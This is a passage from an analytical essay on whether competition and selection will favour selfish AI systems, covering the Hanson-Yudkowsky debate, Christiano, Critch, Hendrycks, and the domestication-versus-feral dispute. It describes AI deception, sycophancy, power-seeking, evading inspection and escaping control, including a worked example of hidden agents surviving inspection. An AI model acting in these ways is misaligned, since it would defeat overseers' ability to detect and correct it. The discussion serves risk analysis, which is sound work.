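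### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Hanson debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a generally intelligent AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it keeps nearly all the improvements to itself. It plans to do this until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

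The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools, including tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have foreseen a technology so well, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should manage what UberTool could not.

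Yudkowsky's answer was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this was largely why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own program improves the program that will make the next improvement. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant, and he did not see why AIs should build on past successes any better than human teams with good tools.

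Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the framework. Hanson listed fifteen factors that influence how far the best competitor in a round of innovation gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when past wins make future wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors buy inputs from each other, share technical standards or find out what the others are doing. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors and added several. One was reproduction, because successful competitors that divide and differentiate are more likely to found a clade, a branching family of descendants. He also thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title for Hanson's post.

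Hanson therefore argued against a local takeoff but still expected rapid change. He titled one post "Emulations Go Foom", and his emulation economy would double every few weeks. Some readers conflated the location of a takeoff with its speed. A post on Econlib sided with Hanson on the grounds that a superintelligence would arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner", without a sudden burst that gave the first mover a dramatic advantage. Hanson did expect a decentralised transition, but few people would call growth that fast gradual.

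The emulation arguments required only a global takeoff, and an early local one would have undermined them. If one lineage ruled from the start, Anna could keep her leisure for as long as the ruler allowed it, no matter how much faster Ben worked. Shulman expected a singleton, but he thought superorganisms would create it by treaty after a period of competition. Hanson's assumption that nobody could redesign an emulation also made a local takeoff less likely, because the owner of the first emulation would have a worker that could be copied cheaply but no shortcut to a much better mind.

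Yudkowsky was concerned instead with what the first mind more powerful than any rival would want, which depended on its designers much more than on any later contest. He pointed out that such a mind could still be friendly if its goals gave it no reason to kill people or order them about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considered the case of a single dominant mind as well as the multipolar one.

### Automated companies and trained systems

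Well before 2022, writers had replaced emulations with other systems in the selection argument, and some had made companies the main competitors. That year is still a convenient boundary between the two versions of the argument because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

In his book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how competition would shape intelligent machines, without assuming brain emulations or a sudden takeoff. He expected engineers to build robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040, after several generations of improving machines. Over decades, competition would push existing companies to automate their workers and eventually their managers. Moravec thought people could live comfortably on the wealth of these companies, provided governments kept taxing and regulating them. Machines that settled in space would be beyond the reach of such laws and would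 compete and evolve freely.

K. Eric Drexler moved further from the emulation picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services help develop new ones, so progress can become fast and recursive, but it happens across an industry instead of inside one mind. Drexler also gave reasons to doubt that selection would produce systems with ambitions of their own. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas developers keep software because it does its task. He also thought competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because a service can propose plans quickly and leave the choice to a person.

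Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) challenged that reassurance. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways to fail, in place of the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, while what they cannot measure slowly gets worse. In the second, training produces what he called "greedy" patterns, which try to expand their own influence. He compared training in this respect to competitive economies and natural ecosystems.

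The second failure works through selection. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that pursues influence for its own sake and understands its situation would also score well, because if it performed badly it would not be deployed and would gain no influence. Developers could not use its score to distinguish it from a system that simply does the task. Drexler is right that developers select for performance, but that does not determine what else they get along with it. How often training would find such systems is an empirical question that Christiano's argument does not resolve.

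Speed matters less here than in the emulation literature. Christiano thought that rapid progress would make both failures worse, but he was worried even about a change that took several years. The danger comes from how much people depend on automated systems. Once people can no longer recover from many systems failing together, a war or a cyberattack could set off a sudden collapse at the end of a gradual process.

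In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger turned from single systems to groups of them. They distinguished one person delegating to one AI from cases with many people, many AIs or both. A method that makes each AI obey its own user would solve the first case, but it would not settle what happens when thousands of obedient systems act for users who compete with each other.

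*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes this concrete with several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. In the best-known story, software takes over the work of managers, and the companies that adopt it outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are certain of the danger, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them.

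The term in the title refers to a process that would continue much the same if different agents carried out its parts. Critch gave wars and economies as obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had advised Critch on the concept, commented as tkgilbert that a market's structure, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, may explain such a failure better than any particular firm's conduct. If one automated company refuses to cut corners, another takes its place. Critch told both fast and slow versions of his stories, so the mechanism does not depend on a particular speed.

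A commenter on the post asked where the harm comes in, since a company that serves its shareholders faithfully can also automate fully, join the trading network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. Competition explains why the company produces so much, but not why it would use its resources against its owners' interests. The objection has force, because a loyal company can reinvest everything while competition is fierce, grow as fast as a disloyal one, and pay its owners later. But the owners can collect only if they keep legal and practical control of a company they no longer understand. The company's loyalty also protects only its owners and does little for shared resources such as water, which companies could together use up even if each served its own shareholders faithfully.

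These texts show that the argument was already changing before 2022. Moravec described automated companies in 1999, and by 2021 Christiano had described selection inside training and Critch had described competition between firms. Neither Christiano's account nor Critch's needed emulations or an economy that doubles in weeks, but both left open what multiplies. Critch's companies vary and differ in success, but they inherit only by imitating one another or buying the same software, which is much less exact than copying a mind. Christiano's patterns persist from one training step to the next, but they have no separate population of descendants until somebody deploys the system. A commercial language model that runs as many identical instances provides the multiplying unit that both accounts lacked.

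### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Texts from 2019 and 2021 could treat a gradual transition as the normal case. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were no longer sure that it was. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei called this process recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but he also has a commercial interest in how people rate the company's progress.

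*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence more fully. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It cites Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures don't measure how much faster models improve when AI does this work, because a company whose AI writes all the code may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

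The debate centers on the return to research, r, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10% and efficiency by 12%, r is 1.2. While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire people and buy computers. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more or better AI researchers. A 10% rise in effort then brings roughly a 12% improvement in efficiency, which brings 12% more effort and a further 14.4% improvement, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the same 10% rise brings an 8% improvement, then 6.4%, and the gains shrink toward zero.

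Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If AI research were fully automated, r stayed at those levels, and nothing else held research up, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

The most direct estimate for the present situation comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. On their calibration, this requires each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of around 9% per point since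 coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Amodei's claim and this estimate are compatible, because AI can make research considerably faster even if each gain is too small to keep the acceleration going by itself. Companies also keep adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. An outside observer would see rapid progress whether the acceleration sustained itself or depended on these added inputs, and could tell which was happening only by knowing how much companies spend on each input, which they largely keep private.

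Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not an independent measurement.

Several bottlenecks could slow the process down. Experiments need computing power, and the limited evidence suggests that a takeoff through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more. Even strong models have gaps in their abilities. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

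Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress can produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose that training depends on two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505. Training is then only about twice as efficient, and further work on the same process can add almost nothing. A company in the middle of such a spurt might easily mistake it for lasting progress.

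By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that everything was happening faster and proposed, among other rules, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The essay shows that one company's leader took the possibility seriously, but the proposal also implies that full self-improvement had not yet happened.

### What the pace means for selection among deployed models

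If the estimate of 9% stays below the threshold, companies keep releasing new models every few months, several companies remain close together, and customers have time to choose. A gradual selection argument fits this case because the competitors survive and their products have successors. People also have years to intervene, as in the earlier two-variant calculation with three-month cycles.

A general acceleration would shorten the cycles, though perhaps not all of them, because customers need time to find out which model serves them better. If companies replaced their models every week, customers would have little time to reward one version before the next arrived. More of the selection would then happen inside the companies, where automated researchers can test a change and keep it if the score improves. That would favour traits that quick tests detect, and a habit that does harm only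 after months of use would spread unless somebody tested for it.

Control depends on how fast AI advances relative to everything else. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that automated development might speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within the company and society's ability to understand and respond. If safety tests and public decisions sped up as much as capabilities did, people would have as many chances to intervene per generation of models as they have now.

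The acceleration might also be limited to the abilities that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from the broader abilities that produce economic value, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. Selection would then become fast in research laboratories but remain slow in hospitals, law firms and schools.

A decisive lead would make an argument that relies on gradual selection largely irrelevant. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. One company or state might then be able to overrule the others, and the traits its models already had would matter more than the traits that further competition might have favored. Chan and colleagues also note that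 the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, an effect Hanson attributed in 2008 to information leaks.

Speed limits would affect both kinds of takeoff. A limit that bound every company would lengthen the cycle and keep leads from widening, but a company that slowed down alone would be like Bostrom's careful country. In his original plan, Amodei therefore called for coordination across the industry and then between governments.

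## The argument from deployed models and competing firms, and the dispute over who selects

Most of the recent debate about selection among AI systems goes back to a March 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which came out four months after ChatGPT. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote it for a general audience. He argued that firms would meet Lewontin's three conditions simply by building and selling AI.

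He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition may weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. It would not help much if some developers built AIs that look after people, because other developers' AIs would do this less and outcompete them.

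### How a product line becomes a population

Hendrycks expects variation because he expects many AI agents. He finds it more plausible that many useful agents will slowly improve than that one agent will jump from incompetence to mastery of everything, which puts him close to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Armies, corporations and private users want different things and will adapt models to suit themselves.

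His version of heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each generation of AI have some resemblance to the one before. Even a model that engineers train from scratch counts if they reuse an architecture or a dataset. He compares this to how Chrome's design spread to a competitor's product without anyone copying Chrome itself, when Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

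As Hendrycks says, any resemblance meets the condition, but a weak resemblance gives weak selection. In the earlier arithmetic, a 10% advantage disappeared when one copy in eleven lost the trait. Engineers who train a new model from scratch may fail to reproduce the trait far more often than that, or may deliberately remove it.

Hendrycks names traits that could create differences in fitness by helping an AI spread, even if it does not want to survive. A useful AI will find more users, and so will one that only appears useful. People who rate a model's answers reward statements they believe, so when they are mistaken, they reward the model for agreeing with them. An AI that is hard to remove also has an advantage. Suppose a company can switch one system off in a minute, while another runs its payroll, stock control and customer accounts. When money is short, the company will cancel the first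 one. An AI that gains influence and resources may also do its job better and so be adopted more widely.

Hendrycks thinks all this could happen very fast, because the speed depends on the number of generations and he imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He is describing a future in which AIs already control their own development, rather than a market in which companies release new models every few months.

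### Why firms and armies hand over control

Hendrycks illustrates the loss of control with a company that uses an AI to write advertisements. At first, staff give it detailed instructions and check the results. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. Then it gets better results by asking the AI for a whole campaign based on past successes. To run a campaign, the AI needs access to a bank account, control over other AIs, and perhaps the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to give an AI this much control has higher costs and loses business to companies that do.

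The companies also choose what limits to set on their agents. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells it not to get caught. Hendrycks argues that the second agent will generally do better, because it has all of the first agent's options and some others.

This reasoning holds only if other people treat both agents alike. An insurer, a bank or a large customer may refuse to deal with a company whose agent might cheat. If outsiders can verify the limit on an agent's options, that limit becomes a selling point, just as pledging a house helps a borrower get a loan. The less scrupulous agent has the advantage where outsiders can't tell the two apart, or don't care.

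In war, the pressure is stronger. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war without them. If the weapons would otherwise bring victory, commanders who care only about the expected loss will deploy them unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as defeat. Their opponents can reason the same way. If both sides deploy such weapons and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so each side underestimates the danger to everyone if it considers only its own weapons.

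Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess and followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn their own internal rules from data, which makes them far more capable and much harder to understand. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they selected for deception or a drive for power, and opaque systems could just as well be harmless.

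### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps something propagate, often at the expense of others, even without any intent to harm. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this leave more descendants.

In this sense, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also calls AIs selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because people then have less control. This definition covers much ordinary automation, so it is easy to show that selfish AIs will spread. By the same definition, a mechanical loom that put weavers out of work was selfish. But a loom cannot resist removal, so Hendrycks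 needs a further argument to get from labour-saving products to AIs that oppose human control.

Part of his answer is that later agents will be able to plan. An intelligent agent with selfish aims could look for ways around its containment, which radiation spreading from a damaged reactor cannot do. He also thinks that AIs able to edit their own values may come to value fitness directly, because any AI that kept a taste for beauty or friendship would lose to one that cared only about spreading. He calls this "fitness convergence", which is close to what Scott Alexander predicted in 2014 for minds that can edit themselves.

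### Why altruism may not extend to people

Animals often help each other, so Hendrycks asks whether the same causes might make AIs helpful to us. One cause is reciprocity. A vampire bat that feeds a hungry member of its group today may need a meal itself next week. But this works only between animals that have something to offer each other. Hendrycks observes that people cooperate with people but rarely with ravens, and he expects highly capable AIs to have about as little use for us as we have for ravens.

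Another cause is kinship. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the relative, and r their relatedness. (Hendrycks's sentence on this has the inequality the wrong way round.) For full siblings r is one half, so help that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3 will spread, because 1.5 is more than 1. Between a person and an AI, r is practically zero and no benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same model, r is close to one. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AIs favour their own kind. Group selection might have the same effect, since a group made up only of AIs would outperform one that carried human members.

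He also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. For that to happen, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans, and AIs must act on them. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. An AI that became a strict utilitarian might conclude that digital minds could use our space and energy to produce more happiness.

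The argument from kinship is weaker than it sounds. Hamilton's rule predicts what spreads when helping a relative leads to more copies of the helper's traits. Two instances of a commercial model are almost identical, but whether the company runs more of them does not normally depend on how they treat each other. Dogs are only distantly related to us, yet most are friendlier to people than wolves are, because people decided which dogs could breed. Hendrycks discusses this kind of human control under the heading of how to train AIs, and treats it as a remedy rather than a normal part of selection.

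### Hendrycks's remedies

None of Hendrycks's remedies is reliable alone, so he recommends combining several. The most direct is to reward AIs for the right behaviour during training, but this is easy to get wrong. He tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and soon began pushing children into the river. To avoid committing an AI to a single faulty goal, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates for different ethical theories and follows their compromise.

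Rewards also cannot remove faults that appear only when nobody is checking. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the AI as well, such as an artificial conscience (a separate module that blocks immoral actions) and tools for inspecting a network's internal workings. He warns that selection may favor AIs that evade these too. For example, an AI might pass an honesty test because it sincerely believes that a dangerous plan is safe.

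Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to stop any one AI from dominating. It would fail if one AI grew stronger than the rest combined, or if the group turned against people. Its aims resemble those of Bostrom's singleton, which could also be an alliance, but Hendrycks wants many AIs with different goals to keep each other in check. He also discusses government regulation, and says unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition itself.

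### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and wages give workers money that other companies compete for. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can stop cooperating if rulers treat them badly enough. Songs, beliefs and customs can spread only through people, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would soon run out of followers. If AIs do the work, staff the army and produce most of what people read, none of these pressures has much force. A government might still treat its citizens well, but it would no longer need their cooperation.

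Here selection acts on institutions. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply has higher costs than its competitors, and a state that protects such companies may fall behind its neighbours, like Bostrom's careful country. Kulveit and colleagues note that Critch and Russell had already described a similar process in 2023, in which institutions automate to act faster and prefer to trade with other automated institutions. Critch's production web grows in the same way.

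The argument depends on the word "partly". Retired people do little paid work, but in many countries they have pensions, because they have votes and legal claims and because other people care about them. Such protections might survive full automation. But political scientists have long debated whether governments that rely on oil revenue are less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. If they are, that would suggest that rights are weaker when rulers don't need the people who hold them.

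*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped short of complete automation, people would keep some bargaining power. Even a small remaining need for their labour could make a large difference. In Hanson's growth model, human wages kept rising with output when human labour had a weight of just 0.05.

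### The objection from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that we can infer much from this, because many very different processes meet them and only some produce selfish creatures.

They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to compare such processes. Each dimension is a feature that populations can have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves or how much their members' success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Typical cases of natural selection, like a population of wild animals, score high on most dimensions. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal cases because their copies don't vary.

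AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Nobody knows what would count as mutation, because engineers choose most changes deliberately. They also make large changes at once, while natural selection mostly works through small ones. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI may inherit traits from many sources besides its predecessor. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people choose which systems to keep and can foresee some of the results.

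Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of his terms. In their view, he shows that AI will undergo natural selection in a weak sense that includes deliberate breeding, but then predicts traits that we should expect only from blind selection, where nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks defended ignoring this difference on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions for natural selection hold, but they argue that it largely determines which traits spread.

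The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for formal models of AI catastrophe, and here even a one-line formula helps. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits change under selection. If copying is perfectly faithful, it says

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is how many copies each variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if variants with the trait leave more copies than the others. Suppose that half of all AI agents are hard to remove. If companies end up running 10% more copies of these in the next cycle and the same number of the others, their share rises from 50% to 52.4%. If companies notice the problem and run 10% fewer, it falls to 47.4%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee that selection will change something, but the direction depends on what the people or processes doing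 the selecting respond to.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. By this standard, today's AI is fully domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Companies will also try to remove any system that seems deceptive or power-seeking, which should put such systems at a disadvantage.

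Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because the danger can come from what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons to kill.

### Does the market count as a breeder?

Hendrycks would reply that competing companies don't behave like a careful breeder. Even if no single company wants dangerous AI, together they might produce it. Boudry and Friederich answer with examples of other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become very safe per unit of energy, despite early fears that competition would lower standards.

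These cases show that competition can improve safety when buyers value it, regulators demand it and courts punish failures. They also show that this depends heavily on people noticing the failures. Plane crashes are widely reported and investigators can usually find the cause, but bad advice from a chatbot may cause harm months later, and the person who followed it may never connect the two. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so it can go wrong in many more ways, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. They reply that breeders, despite producing some poisonous potatoes, managed for centuries without knowing any genetics.

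They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted that systems with even a slight edge in serving us would multiply. But what customers want may differ from what they reward, and either may come with something they can't detect. The market's effects differ in these cases.

Selection works much as Domingos expected, and customers get what they want, when they can judge the result quickly and suffer the consequences of mistakes themselves. For example, a programmer whose AI assistant writes broken code will find out the same afternoon and can switch to another product.

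Selection by people can go wrong when they reward something other than what they would choose on reflection. Someone who asks an AI about a business plan may give a higher rating to the answer that praises it, then lose money on the plan a year later. If the company trains its next model on such ratings, or keeps the version with the most renewals, flattery spreads. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that rewarding AIs for what people believe would have this result. In his 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that current models can be annoyingly sycophantic, but he treats this as a sign of successful domestication. Both descriptions are reasonable, because people bred the trait through their own choices but few of them would have asked for it.

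Buyers and users may also be different people. An employer who buys software to sort job applications sees that it saves time, while the applicants it wrongly rejects have no say in whether the employer renews the contract.

Traits that nobody can detect are a harder case for Hendrycks. If customers can't tell two models apart in any way, they have no reason to buy more of one than the other, and the share of each changes only by chance. A hidden trait spreads if it also brings a visible advantage. Volkswagen's software brought one, because it let cars pass the emissions test without the expense of keeping emissions low all the time.

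Hendrycks needs to explain why each harmful trait would come with something that buyers reward. The reason is clear enough for flattery and for products that are hard to replace, but much less clear for a general drive for power, because a customer may like an agent that finds resources for a task but will object if it uses them for something else. How far companies can select against such a drive depends on whether they would notice it.

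### Deception and the limits of selection by breeders

An AI that understood how people select it might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent would do this if it could, but they suspect the argument is circular. The agent must already be selfish to have a motive to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They add that a properly Darwinian account needs deception to build up over many generations without designers ever selecting effectively against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that.

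The charge of circularity applies to a story in which an obedient AI starts to deceive its makers to protect a selfishness it doesn't yet have, but not to Christiano's 2019 account, in which training produces bad behaviour by accident. If developers then discard the models that misbehave in tests and release those that misbehave only elsewhere, selection concentrates a fault it did not create. Whether this counts as natural selection is mostly a matter of definition, and Boudry and Friederich admit that the distinction would be little comfort after a catastrophe.

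Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs have "gone feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Selection would then probably favour AIs that resist control. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that this will happen, by accident or because someone wants it to.

They doubt, however, that a highly intelligent AI would leave its own evolution to chance, since it could plan its successors even without humans in control. This may be right, but it gives people little comfort, because the AI could breed its successors for its own purposes. Human breeders do the same with cattle, and the cattle have not always benefited.

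### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In 2026 the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It also distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not.

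The distinction closely matches Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, the PNAS paper also accepts that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. The two sides disagree about how secure that control is.

The computer experiment Tierra was a confined ecosystem. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody set them a goal. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived off other parasites. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of AI development moving closer to such an ecosystem. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the result is useful and new. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems. An agent has descendants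 only if it does well on them, so he counts the system as breeding.

Boudry and Friederich had also argued that natural selection has less effect when lineages mix, as they do when companies copy each other. But bacteria mix their lineages all the time, and it often helps them adapt. For example, they can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated strains that have already evolved it. Open Forum reports a suggestion from the PNAS paper that an AI might similarly work out which abilities it needs and find the code for them. Mixing makes lineages harder to trace, but it may also spread useful traits faster.

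Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers breed cows for milk, which has little effect on whether they can control the cows, whereas companies select AI for intelligence, the trait that allowed people to control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent with access to email, payment systems and servers has more ways to escape control, and it can make better use of each as it becomes more capable.

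They also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. Even if the company selected for obedience, a social media platform may select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for hacking skill. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders. Dogs and crops also came from thousands of people with different tastes, and he expects different tastes to shape AI in different ways. He accepts that the results may be harmful, as cigarettes are, but he blames the people who want the profit.

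Selectors' tastes will keep AIs diverse only if those tastes really differ. Ten platforms that all make money from attention will select for much the same thing. It makes little difference to someone addicted to a product whether anyone intended the addiction. But who selects does matter for the remedy, because a court can fine a company that breeds addictive software and a legislature can change what is profitable, while neither can do much about a population of AIs that copies itself.

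### Can breeders see what they are breeding?

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", in which he argued that the authors had overstated how close the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding itself can go wrong. As AIs become more complex, people can judge them only by their "phenotype", what they do rather than how they work inside, so testers may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

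Testers need about three million conversations without a catastrophic failure to be 95% sure that a model fails this way in no more than one conversation in a million. At that rate, a model that has ten million conversations a day would fail catastrophically about ten times a day. The three-million figure assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked like this. People bred dogs for thousands of years by looking at the dogs, with no idea of the underlying genetics or embryology. That is correct, but the consequences of a mistake are different. A dog with a dangerous temper can bite only the people near it, and its littermates may be calm. All instances of a deployed model share the same weights, so an unusual request that triggers a failure in one may well trigger it in all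 of them.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's markings fool birds, and moths with better markings leave more offspring. But a deployed model's future copies, he says, don't depend on whether it deceives successfully. When a model produces a deceptive answer, it is imitating the deceptive people in its training data.

The behaviour may well come from imitation, but deception can still affect how widely a model spreads. If users keep paying for a model because it misleads them about the quality of its work, the company has reason to run more copies of it and to build the next model in the same way. Boudry's better point is that companies usually retrain models after people discover deceptive behaviour, which makes deception a disadvantage, at least when it is discovered.

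### Control that selects for resistance

In the PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare incomplete control of AI to an antibiotic that kills most bacteria but leaves the resistant ones, which then multiply. Similarly, an attempt to remove unwanted AIs selects for those that can evade removal, unless it removes every one.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead the people in charge. Out of 1,000 harmful AI agents, 990 have a fault that inspectors catch 50% of the time in each cycle, and 10 have a better-hidden version that inspectors catch only 2% of the time. The agents that escape inspection grow in number by 10% per cycle. The number of obvious agents therefore falls by 45% per cycle (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55), while the number of hidden ones rises by 7.8% (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078).

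| Cycle | Obvious | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 24 |

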